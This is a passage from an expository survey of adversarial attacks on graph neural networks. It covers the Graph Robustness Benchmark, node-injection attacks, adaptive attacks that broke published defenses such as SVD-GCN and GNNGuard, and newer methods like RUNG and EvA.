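Most of the 12 defenses filtered out papers that looked fake, such as those with a feature value above 0.4 or more than 90 links. These filters relied on the contest's limits, because attackers had good reason to use feature values near 2 and close to 100 links. An attacker who knew about these two filters could stay just under both thresholds and still add 45,000 links. The lower feature values would weaken the attack, though, since in a linear model, reducing a fake paper's features from 2 to 0.4 cuts its influence to a fifth.

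Pham, Pham and Dang, in *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*, describe an approach of this kind for the contest data. Their attack placed links at random and then used gradients to choose features. Their defense filtered and normalized the features before training a GCN, and they picked the final models partly by testing them on attacks they had generated.

### A fake paper in the four-paper example

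In the earlier toy example, a single GCN layer gives "neuron" a weight of 1 and "protein" a weight of −3, and a negative score means biology. Now the attacker injects one fake paper and links it to paper 1, which contains only "neuron". The attacker can set each of the fake paper's two features to any value between −1 and 1.

Paper 1 gets 1/3 from itself, 1/√6 from paper 2 and 1/√6 times the fake paper's own score. The last column is for a defense that deletes any link between papers whose features have a cosine similarity of zero or less. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.)

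| Fake paper's features (neuron, protein) | Its own score | Similarity to paper 1 | Paper 1's score, no defense | Paper 1's score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake paper | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −3 | 0 | −0.48 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −4 | −0.71 | −0.89 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0.71 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Linking paper 1 to a real biology paper lowered its score to −0.26. A fake paper with the same word lowers the score to −0.48, because the fake paper has no other links and so gets more weight. The most damaging fake paper, (−1, 1), is also the least similar to paper 1, so the filter easily removes it. The fake paper in the last row does less harm, but it passes the filter and still changes the prediction.

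### What GRB's attacker can do

The setting that THUDM's *Graph Robustness Benchmark* repository describes has four conditions:

- Injection: the attacker can add nodes but not alter existing ones. The reasoning is that fake accounts are easier to create than real accounts are to hack.
- Evasion: the defender trains on clean data, and the attack comes afterwards.
- Inductive learning: the model never has the test nodes during training, even without their labels.
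- Black-box access: neither side knows the other's method.

GRB also supports attacks that change existing edges, which its developers added in August 2021.

The black-box attacker still has a lot of information. Chen, Yang and colleagues use the same setting in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, where the attacker may have the graph and the training labels and may use them to train a surrogate. In the terms used earlier, this is a gray-box attacker.

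The 2020 pre-attacked graphs test poisoning, while GRB tests evasion, so a good GRB score doesn't show that a defense works on a poisoned training graph. Some defenses also can't be tested this way. Pro-GNN, for example, learns a cleaned version of one particular graph during training, so Chen and colleagues left it out of their experiments in this setting.

### Datasets and difficulty levels

GRB has five datasets. The largest has 33 times as many nodes as Pubmed, the largest of the graphs released in 2020.

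| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 302 | 7 |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 768 | 6 |
| grb-flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 500 | 7 |
| grb-reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 602 | 41 |
| grb-aminer | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 100 | 18 |

These versions of Cora and Citeseer differ from the ones in earlier sections. For example, grb-cora has 302 continuous features instead of 1,433 binary ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

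The original features have very different ranges. In grb-flickr they run from −0.90 to 269.96. An attacker allowed to use that whole range could create nodes with enormous influence, so Zheng and colleagues converted each value $x$ to

$$x' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right),$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A value two standard deviations above the mean becomes 0.70, and one ten standard deviations above it becomes 0.94.

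Everyone uses the same split, which takes node degree into account. Zheng and colleagues ranked the nodes by number of links and excluded the top and bottom 5% from testing. They divided the rest into three equal groups and drew a test set from each, with 10% of all nodes in each set. The remaining nodes form the training set (60% of all nodes) and the validation set (10%). On grb-cora, each test set has about 268 papers and the training set has 1,608.

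The groups are called easy, medium and hard according to how hard their nodes are to attack. A node with few neighbors is easy to attack because each new neighbor makes up a large share of what the model averages. The results on grb-aminer fit this. Under TDGIA, the strongest attack in the published table, the accuracy of an undefended graph attention network (GAT) fell from 59.9% to 42.4% on the easy nodes, from 68.4% to 62.5% on the medium ones and from 75.8% to 75.0% on the hard ones. An average over all test nodes would hide how much more accuracy fell on poorly connected papers.

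### From a table of scores to a ranking

Each GRB leaderboard is a grid with attacks as rows and defenses as columns. Zheng and colleagues ran each attack 10 times and reported the mean accuracy. To rank the defenses, they sorted each one's scores from lowest to highest, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and took a weighted average:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}.$$

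The attack that hurts a defense most therefore counts four times as much as the second most harmful, and nine times as much as the third. This is the calculation for the undefended GAT on all the grb-aminer test nodes:

| Attack | Accuracy | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 56.63 | 0.671 | 37.97 |
| SPEIT | 63.58 | 0.168 | 10.66 |
| PGD | 66.14 | 0.075 | 4.93 |
| FGSM | 66.15 | 0.042 | 2.77 |
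| Random injection | 66.23 | 0.027 | 1.78 |
| No attack | 68.02 | 0.019 | 1.27 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **59.37** |

The total matches the published score of 59.37 when the accuracy without an attack is counted as a sixth score. Without it, GAT's score would be 59.21.

The formula stops a defense from ranking at the top if it resists many weak attacks but fails against one strong one. But the ranking score is a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than the lowest accuracy in the same column. GAT's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 56.63%, and its ranking score is almost three points higher. Adding a very weak attack to the table would also raise the score slightly, but could not raise the minimum. On grb-aminer, the 10 published defenses are in the same order whether ranked by the score or by the minimum.

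Averaging over 10 runs also hides some variation. GAT's score under TDGIA is 56.63 ± 6.75, so the damage from the same attack with the same budget varied widely from run to run.

The formula for attacks reverses this by sorting the defenses' scores from highest to lowest, so an attack ranks well if it lowers the scores of the most robust defenses. Both rankings change as people add methods. Zheng and colleagues also varied the budget and found that the order of the methods stayed nearly the same, so each leaderboard uses one fixed budget.

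To add an attack or a defense, researchers fill in an online form and must follow the benchmark's evaluation and reproducibility rules. The THUDM team promises in its repository to check the result within a week. The repository also has the datasets, the attacked graphs, the trained models and a script that reproduces a whole leaderboard, which make the scores much easier to check than those in most of the defense papers described earlier.

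### Normalization and adversarial training

Zheng and colleagues started with seven ordinary graph models, twelve attacks and three specialized defenses (RGCN, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard). They then added two general techniques that work with almost any model.

Layer normalization rescales each node's list of numbers at the input and after each layer except the last, which reduces the influence of fake nodes with extreme features. In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked data. Most earlier researchers had created that data by altering the existing graph, but Zheng and colleagues found that injecting fake nodes during training also worked well.

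The table shows percentage accuracy on all grb-aminer test nodes for the ten highest-ranked models. LN stands for layer normalization and AT for adversarial training. SGCN, GIN and TAGCN are ordinary graph models, like GCN and GAT.

| Model | No attack | Random injection | SPEIT | TDGIA | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT + AT | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| RGCN + AT | 65.8 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
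| SGCN + LN | 66.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| RGCN | 65.9 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| GCN + LN | 66.2 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| GAT + LN | 68.5 | 67.5 | 64.0 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| GIN + LN | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| TAGCN + LN | 64.9 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| TAGCN + AT | 67.1 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 59.8 |
| GAT | 68.0 | 66.2 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 59.4 |

Adversarial training raised GAT's ranking score by more than eight points and lowered its accuracy without an attack by only 0.1 points. Layer normalization raised the ranking score by about two points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that these two general techniques outperform the earlier specialized defenses, and recommended using the two techniques as baselines for future work.

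On grb-aminer, the evidence for that conclusion is mixed. RGCN is the only specialized defense in the comparison, because the other two need the full adjacency matrix, which has 435 billion entries and would take about 1.7 terabytes in single precision. RGCN without any additions ranked fourth, ahead of four of the five models with layer normalization and one of the two ordinary models with adversarial training. GAT with adversarial training was the clear winner.

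Zheng and colleagues found that both techniques generally helped on all five datasets, but that no model came first on every one. They advised against judging a model's robustness without considering the graph. Their seven ordinary models don't include an MLP, so this table doesn't show which defenses do better than a model that ignores the edges.

### Attacks that still come from a surrogate

All the injection attacks in the table except random injection are transfer attacks, so each score can overstate a defense's robustness by an unknown amount, just like a score on a pre-attacked graph.

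The attacks seem to lose much of their strength when transferred from the surrogate to other models. PGD and FGSM both use gradients to find harmful features for the fake nodes. Across the ten models above, average accuracy was 66.7% without an attack, 65.9% under either PGD or FGSM, and 65.8% under random injection. Optimizing the fake nodes against the surrogate therefore gave the attacker no advantage over random injection. However, these are the ten most robust models, and the gradient attacks may have worked better on others.

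The scores for GAT with adversarial training are even harder to interpret. They stay between 67.7% and 68.0% whatever the attack, and three of the five attacks leave accuracy slightly higher than with no attack. The model may be very robust, or the fake nodes that would fool it may differ from those that fool the surrogate. An attack computed on this model, which the released weights make possible, could help decide between these explanations. But it would fall outside the black-box setting because the attacker would know the defense.

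### Fake nodes that resemble their neighbors

Chen and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the kind of transfer attack. They tested 38 defended and undefended models in GRB's setting, using GRB's code for two attacks and taking four of their six datasets from GRB.

They began by explaining why injection is so effective against an undefended model. Suppose an attacker who can change edges would add one between nodes $u$ and $v$. An attacker who can inject nodes could instead link a fake node to both, with features that have the same effect on $u$. The attacker could then adjust the features to do more harm. For a linearized model with fixed weights, Chen and colleagues proved that the best injection attack is at least as harmful as the best edge attack with the same budget. (The comparison counts one fake node as equal to one changed edge, although in this construction each fake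 node brings two links.)

Chen and colleagues also proved that, in this construction, each gradient step of the adjustment leaves the fake node's similarity to its target the same or lower. In the toy example, likewise, the most harmful fake paper was the least similar one. A defense that deletes links between dissimilar nodes can then remove the fake links. Chen and colleagues call such a defense a homophily defender, and GNNGuard is their main example. Under idealized assumptions about the features, they proved that a homophily defender makes this kind of injection attack no more harmful than the edge attack it came from.

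Their remedy was to add a reward for similarity to the attacker's objective:

$$\min \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u.$$

The attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the surrogate makes many mistakes. $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of fake nodes, and $h_u$ is the similarity between a fake node's features and a weighted sum of its neighbors' features. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fake nodes resemble their neighbors more but do less harm to an undefended model.

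The attacker still uses an undefended GCN as the surrogate, now with three layers. The attacker's only added knowledge is that some defenders look for dissimilar neighbors. The table gives the score, in percent, of the best model of each type against TDGIA with and without the similarity term. "Combined defenses" is the group that Chen and colleagues rated extremely robust, after adding layer normalization and adversarial training to their tests.

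| Dataset | Homophily defenders, no attack | Homophily defenders, TDGIA | Homophily defenders, TDGIA + similarity | Combined defenses, TDGIA | Combined defenses, TDGIA + similarity | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 84.1 |
| Arxiv | 70.8 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 52.5 |

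On Cora, ordinary TDGIA lowered the best homophily defender's score by about two points, and the version with the similarity term lowered it by 29. On all four datasets, the version with the similarity term brought even the best homophily defender below the features-only baseline. Chen and colleagues concluded that simple homophily defenders "are essentially not robust".

The order of the defenses also changed. Under ordinary TDGIA on Cora, a homophily defender had the highest score in the middle group, which Chen and colleagues labeled "robust". When the attack included the similarity term, another defense in that group led with 73.4%, 16 points ahead of the best homophily defender. On Citeseer and Computers, a homophily defender still led the group, although its score fell. GRB's finding that rankings barely change with the budget therefore doesn't extend to changes in the type of attack.

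An average over many models can hide these effects. Across all the models on Cora, mean accuracy was 66.9% under ordinary TDGIA and 65.2% with the similarity term, because the term strengthens the attack against some models and weakens it against others. GRB's formula for ranking attacks gives most of the weight to the most robust defense, so it would show a larger change, but not the collapse of the homophily defenders.

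The combined defenses performed much better in this test, which supports Zheng and colleagues' advice to use normalization and adversarial training as baselines. They did less well when the attacker concentrated on selected target nodes. The strongest attacks with the similarity term reduced the best combined defense to 77.2% on Computers, 39.5% on Arxiv and 28.9% on Aminer, below the features-only baselines of 84.1%, 52.5% and 32.8%. The Arxiv baseline is identical in both tests, so it may not have been measured on the targeted nodes. On Reddit, the best combined defense stayed 14 points above the baseline.

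### Upkeep

GRB has had little visible maintenance since its first year. The latest announcement on THUDM's project page is from November 2021, when the final version of the paper came out. The software is still at version 0.1.0 and requires a 2021 release of PyTorch. As of December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Graph Robustness Benchmark* page, the code had last changed on November 6, 2023, and the repository had seven open issues. It had 91 GitHub stars at that time, about a third as many as the Pro-GNN repository with the older pre-attacked graphs.

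## Re-testing defenses with attacks that know them

The Graph Robustness Benchmark ran the same attacks on every defense, and all the optimized ones were generated against a surrogate model. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead designed a separate set of attacks for each of seven popular defenses. By their summary measure, the defenses were on average 40% less robust than they had appeared under transfer attacks, and almost half did worse than an undefended GCN.

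### Seven defenses in four settings

They chose the seven defenses from their survey of 49, preferring highly cited work from well-known venues with public code. They took one from each category, except for one category from which they took both Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, because both were popular and they rely on unrelated principles. The others were Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. They fixed the list before running any experiment and reported results for all seven, so they did not pick only the defenses that broke.

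They excluded adversarial training because it needs a clean graph, which a defender facing poisoning doesn't have. An adaptive poisoning attack on it would also have to differentiate through many smaller attacks, and they suspected that its reported gains on graphs came from other tricks. Their results therefore don't cover the technique behind the top-ranked model on GRB's largest dataset.

The study tested every defense on Cora ML and Citeseer, using five random splits of each dataset into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. It covered four settings: global poisoning, global evasion, local poisoning and local evasion. The budget for global attacks went up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 links, and could make up to twice as many flips as the target had links.

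Many of the defenses did badly with their original settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues didn't want to dismiss a good method because of poor settings, so they retuned the defenses for robustness against adaptive attacks while keeping clean accuracy constant. They tuned the GCN the same way, which made it a harder baseline to beat.

For each budget, they ran several attacks and kept the most damaging result. One was projected gradient descent, or PGD, the method behind the topology attack. PGD gives every possible flip a probability between 0 and 1, adjusts all the probabilities together by following gradients, and scales them back whenever they exceed the budget. It then samples 100 graphs from those probabilities and keeps the one with the highest loss. For poisoning, they added a new version called Meta-PGD, which uses meta-gradients, as Metattack does, but can revise its earlier choices.

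The local attacks were mostly brute force. In each round, the attacker tries every possible flip around the target on the defended model and keeps the best one. This method is adaptive for any defense and needs no gradients.

### A score with the MLP as its floor

Accuracy falls as the budget grows, so each defense has a curve, $c(b)$, that gives its accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$. To turn a global curve into one number, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the area between it and the accuracy of an MLP:

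$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right)db.$$

Here $b_0$ is the budget at which the defense's accuracy has fallen to the MLP's, $a_{\text{MLP}}$, and losses beyond that point don't count. They scaled the result so that the MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%. In the local settings, they used the whole area under the curve because nearly every target fails before the budget runs out.

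A 40% drop in this score is not a 40-point drop in accuracy. In this invented example, one defense's accuracy falls linearly under each type of attack, and the MLP's accuracy is 66%.

| | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no flips | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy with 2% of edges flipped | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Accuracy with 4% of edges flipped | 75.0 | 69.0 |
| Budget at which accuracy reaches 66% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
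| Area above the MLP | 72.0 | 43.2 |

The area shrinks by 40%, although the two attacks differ by only three points of accuracy at a 2% budget. This means the attacker needs 40% fewer flips to make the graph useless to the model.

### How much robustness disappeared

For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary GCN and applied the resulting perturbations to each defense. Scores under the adaptive attacks were 40% lower on average on Cora ML, and the drop on Citeseer was similar. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

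Almost half of the defenses were less robust than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about the same. SVD-GCN did worst. On Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 24% after a global poisoning attack on 2.5% of the edges (up to 126 flips), and to 9% after an evasion attack on 5% (up to 253 flips). Random guessing among the seven topics would give about 14%.

GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage over the GCN in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora ML, so even a real gain may not carry over to another graph. Three of the four people who ran this study had also helped develop Soft-Median-GDC, so an independent check of that result is useful. Hou and colleagues later provided one, described below.

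Robustness didn't seem to reduce accuracy on clean data. The models that were most accurate without an attack also tended to score highest under attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues cautioned that a stronger defense might still reduce clean accuracy.

They tried one larger graph, a citation network of about 170,000 papers called arXiv. Jaccard similarity doesn't suit its continuous features, so their filter used cosine similarity instead. The filtered model was more robust than a GCN under a transfer attack and slightly less robust under an adaptive one. They ran this test with only one random seed.

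### How SVD-GCN broke

SVD-GCN keeps only the largest singular components of the adjacency matrix, in these experiments the top 50. Nettack works poorly against it because Nettack flips links to poorly connected papers, which has little effect on those components.

Attacking SVD-GCN directly with gradients doesn't work well. A tiny change to the graph can greatly change the singular value decomposition of its adjacency matrix, which makes the gradients unstable and of little use to the attacker. An attack that only ran PGD on the defended model could therefore fail and make SVD-GCN look robust.

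Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating this step. They estimated in advance how much of each new link would survive it. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the directions of the $r$ layers that the defense keeps, then

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

$P_{ii}$ is near 1 for a paper that dominates one of the kept layers and near 0 for one that barely appears in them. $W_{ij}$ is the estimated share of a flip between papers $i$ and $j$ that remains in the kept layers.

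In a small invented graph, two hubs are each linked to nine papers that have no other links, and four other papers form two separate linked pairs. The four strongest layers each have a singular value of 3 and describe the hubs' links. The layers that describe the pairs have a singular value of 1. If SVD-GCN keeps four layers, it reproduces the hubs' links exactly and erases the links within the pairs, even though those links are genuine.

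The table compares the estimate for each of four possible new links with the link's weight after SVD-GCN processes the changed graph. An ordinary link has a weight of 1.

| New link | Estimate $W_{ij}$ | Weight after processing |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two hubs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between a hub and a paper in a pair | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Between a neighbor of one hub and a neighbor of the other | 0.11 | 0.25 |
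| Between papers in different pairs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimate is rough, but it correctly separates the useful links from the useless one. An attacker who follows it will link papers to hubs, as the successful attacks on the real SVD-GCN did.

During the search, the attacker replaces the defense's processing step, written $\mathrm{LRA}$ for low-rank approximation, with

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W,$$

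where $\delta A$ contains the flips and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The right-hand side has stable gradients. The same weights also work in other attacks: Mujkanovic and colleagues added $\log W$ to Nettack's scores and had the brute-force attack skip links with a weight below 0.2. They used the approximation only to find flips, then measured accuracy on the complete, unmodified defense.

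LowBlow, the earlier attack that Entezari and colleagues designed for SVD-GCN, did less damage than the later attack, even though it had the unfair advantage of being able to assign fractional weights to many pairs of papers. The later attack could only add or remove whole links.

### The work behind each attack

Experienced researchers developed a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour and one on SVD-GCN in three days. Mujkanovic and colleagues warned that the total effort is hard to quantify. Most of the effort went into solving problems that had made the defenses hard to attack but had little to do with real robustness.

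| Defense | Problem for the attacker | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | The filter deletes many of the new links | Restrict Nettack to links that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Gradients are unstable | Use the weights $W$ |
| RGCN | Calculations through training become unstable | Raise a tiny constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack |
| Pro-GNN | The flips work only if the defender trains with the same random seed | Attack several models with different seeds |
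| GNNGuard | The filter hides some links from the gradient, and calculations become unstable | Let gradients reach the filtered links, and raise a constant from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| GRAND | Random changes to the features make the search noisy | Fix the random seed and start from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Links that don't exist yet have no gradient | Compare each node with all others during the search, and start from an attack on another model |

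Attacking Pro-GNN also required other tricks. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped the defense's low-rank term during the search because it was slow and awkward to differentiate, and they started Meta-PGD from an attack on a GCN. They reported that the attack needed all of these steps to succeed. A researcher who had tried only the obvious attack on Pro-GNN would have overestimated its robustness.

The new attack also lowered the estimated robustness of Soft-Median-GDC, even though Geisler and colleagues had already attacked this defense, their own, directly with gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a defense should make a reasonable effort to break it, and they published their methods to make this easier.

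*GPromptShield* (2026) describes an alternative to defenses built on one hand-picked property. The defender generates attacks and trains a detector on the resulting links. The detector becomes part of the defended model, so an adaptive attacker would have to fool it too. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that detectors of adversarial images can be easy to fool.

### The 40% figure and the released graphs

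The 40% figure is not a correction factor for the scores in earlier defense papers, so it doesn't imply that Pro-GNN's 73.3% on the 20% Cora graph should be 44%. The figure describes an area above the MLP, not accuracy. It is also an average that includes SVD-GCN's near-total collapse, so it doesn't describe a typical defense.

The transfer attack in this comparison also didn't come from the released files. For each global budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several new attacks on an untuned GCN and transferred the most effective one. They expected this to be slightly stronger than the transfer attacks in most papers. If so, the gap between an adaptive attack and a typical published test could be larger than 40%. They also retuned the defenses, which could have changed the gap.

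The clean graphs, at least, seem to be the same. Their Cora ML has exactly as many nodes and edges as the graph that the 2020 release calls Cora, and their Citeseer also matches the released version. Someone could therefore compute adaptive attacks for the release's split and budgets and compare the results directly with the published scores. No published study appears to have done this.

In *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, Eliasof, Murari and colleagues (2023) tested a defense that adjusts the graph and the node features together. They used both long-standing benchmarks and the newer attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had released. They acknowledged that researchers should ideally develop a defense and an adaptive attack on it together, but noted that such an attack is difficult to design. The newer graphs predate their model, so none of them contains an attack aimed at it.

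### Attacks transferred between defenses

Mujkanovic and colleagues also transferred every global attack on Cora ML to all the other models. They tested seven defenses and the GCN under both poisoning and evasion, which gave 16 cases. In 15 of them, the attack designed for a model hurt it more than an attack transferred from any other single model.

Some of the transferred attacks were still strong, especially those computed on Pro-GNN. For poisoning, combining the attacks on RGCN and Pro-GNN gave the strongest or nearly the strongest transfer attack on every model. Adding the attacks on Soft-Median-GDC helped only slightly. For evasion, no combination was clearly the strongest.

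This result is another reason to include published defenses among the surrogates when testing against attackers with limited knowledge.

It also gave Mujkanovic and colleagues the idea of a "robustness unit test", named after the short automatic checks that programmers run on their code. They released the graphs from their strongest attacks so others could test new defenses on them. If even one of these graphs removes a defense's advantage, that is enough to show the defense isn't robust in the worst case, without designing a new attack.

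The unit test is a better collection of pre-attacked graphs than the 2020 release because it covers eight target models instead of one undefended surrogate, and five splits instead of one. But it has the same basic limitation, because the flips don't change with the defense being tested.

SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection contained no attacks on it, because the attack that breaks it relies on links between very well-connected papers, which attacks on the other models rarely use. A new defense could have an equally unusual weakness, so one that passes should still be tested with an adaptive attack.

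### The same defenses under both kinds of attack

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested many of the same defenses and introduced its own, RUNG. It reported accuracy under both transfer and adaptive attacks, which shows how much of each defense's lead depended on the type of attack. The table gives accuracy on Cora ML, in percent, after global evasion attacks on 20% of the edges. TWIRLS is another model that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes.

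| Model | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack | Lead over GCN, transfer | Lead over GCN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 62.1 | 60.9 | – | – |
| RGCN | 64.4 | 59.8 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 64.8 | 63.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 68.4 | 60.0 | 6.3 | −0.9 |
| GRAND | 70.0 | 61.6 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Soft-Median | 73.0 | 69.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| GNNGuard | 74.8 | 63.1 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| TWIRLS | 76.8 | 66.9 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
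| RUNG | 81.3 | 71.8 | 19.2 | 10.9 |
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

GNNGuard's lead over the GCN shrinks from 12.7 points under the transfer attack to 2.2 under the adaptive one. Its slack under the transfer attack was at least 11.7 points, while the GCN's was at least 1.2. GNNGuard also drops from slightly ahead of Soft-Median to more than six points behind it. Five of the defenses fall below the MLP under the adaptive attack, compared with two under the transfer attack.

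These results support the finding that Soft-Median-GDC keeps much of its advantage. The evidence for GRAND is weaker, because it barely beats the GCN in this test and is also less than one point ahead on Citeseer at the same budget. It does better against local attacks on Citeseer, where it classifies 44% of the targets correctly at a budget of half their links, compared with 27% for the GCN.

Local attacks did much more damage. When the budget equaled the target's number of links, GNNGuard classified 14% of the targets on Cora ML correctly. Zhang and Zitnik had reported 70.5% on Cora using Nettack with the same relative budget. The tests also differ in other ways, such as the choice of targets and the use of evasion instead of poisoning, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

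RUNG came first in the global test. In models such as Soft-Median, each unusual neighbor can shift the result only a little, but the shifts add up as the attacker adds more links. RUNG instead cuts a link completely when its two nodes are too different. Before normalization, the weight of a link is

$$w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $y$ is the difference between the two nodes' current representations and $\gamma$ is a threshold. With $\gamma = 3$, the weight is 0.67 for a difference of 1, 0.17 for a difference of 2, and zero for a difference of 3 or more.

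RUNG's advantage is mainly at large attack budgets. With 5% of Cora ML's edges flipped, RUNG scored 78.9% under adaptive attack and Soft-Median scored 78.6%. The difference was just as small at 10%. Hou and colleagues listed this as a limitation.

RUNG's results on Citeseer show that a transfer test can be misleading even for a good defense. Its accuracy was 74.3% on the clean graph and 74.1% after a transfer attack on 40% of the edges, so the attack seemed to have almost no effect. The adaptive attack with the same budget reduced accuracy to 65.3%, below the MLP's 67.7%.

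These numbers may also overstate RUNG's robustness. Links the model cuts have no gradient, much like those GNNGuard's filter hides. Mujkanovic and colleagues turned off that filter during their attack, but Hou and colleagues don't mention turning off RUNG's cutoff during their PGD attack. However, they also tried attacks transferred from every baseline model, and all were weaker than the direct attack. If missing gradients had badly weakened the direct attack, one of the transferred attacks might well have beaten it.

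Two of the results need caution for other reasons. Hou and colleagues listed Elastic GNN among the three strongest existing models under adaptive local attack, but they explain in a footnote that they didn't know how to attack it adaptively and used the unit-test method instead. They also reported identical scores for Soft-Median on Citeseer under transfer and adaptive attacks at every budget, which suggests that they copied one row into the wrong table.

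A much larger study, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found only marginal differences between PR-BCD attacks computed on a fixed surrogate and those computed on the defended model. PR-BCD is a version of PGD that saves memory by considering only a random selection of node pairs at a time. The study covers more than 453,000 experiments with attacks on individual nodes.

This doesn't show that adaptation is unimportant, because the study explicitly leaves out attacks designed to get around a particular defense's main mechanism. Mujkanovic and colleagues spent days developing attacks of this kind. Running a standard attack on a defended model may add little if the defense's filter or unstable calculations still block the gradients, so an attack described as adaptive can still be weak.

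### Searching without gradients

Most of the adaptive attacks described so far use gradients, which don't show how flips interact. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which two flips raise the model's loss together but lower it individually, so a gradient-based attacker would avoid both.

Their attack, EvA, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random sets of flips, each within the budget, and repeats these steps:

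1. Apply each set of flips to the graph and measure the model's accuracy.
2. Choose the sets that lower accuracy most.
3. Combine parts of these sets to make new ones.
4. Replace a few flips at random, with at least one end of each new link at a node that the model still classifies correctly.

EvA needs only the model's predictions, so the attacker can run it directly on any defense without the repairs that gradient attacks required, but it must run the model a very large number of times. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, on average across their experiments.

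The table shows its effect on an undefended GCN on Cora ML, in percent accuracy, compared with PR-BCD.

| Edges flipped | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

Most of the improvement over a basic genetic algorithm came from measuring accuracy directly. At the 5% budget, a basic version that used cross-entropy left the GCN with 78.9% accuracy. Measuring accuracy instead reduced that to 54.0%, and better random changes reduced it to 53.0%.

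The scores in the table are for evasion in the inductive setting. Akhondzadeh and colleagues preferred this setting because a model that has already seen the whole clean graph could resist evasion by remembering it. They also ran a transductive test on Cora ML, which is closer to the experiments by Mujkanovic and colleagues. EvA's advantage was much smaller in that test, where at a 15% budget EvA and two gradient-based attacks all left the GCN with between 58.7% and 60.8% accuracy. The 11% average therefore can't simply be added to the earlier 40%, and it doesn't cover poisoning, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test.

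In the inductive setting, though, EvA shows that even the undefended GCN can be much less robust than earlier attacks suggested. Researchers had been improving gradient attacks on this model for years, but a different kind of search still found graphs on which its accuracy was more than 13 points lower. This also makes comparisons with the GCN less certain, because a defense that seems less robust than the GCN might look better if both faced a stronger attack.

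Soft-Median-GDC again held up better than most. By flipping about 5% of the edges, EvA pushed the accuracy of many ordinary and defended models below that of the MLP, but it needed a budget of at least 20% to do the same to Soft-Median-GDC. EvA still damaged Soft-Median-GDC significantly more than PR-BCD did. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested GCNs with adversarial training, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had left out, and EvA again beat the earlier attacks.

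## Effects of splits, target nodes, tuning and repeated runs

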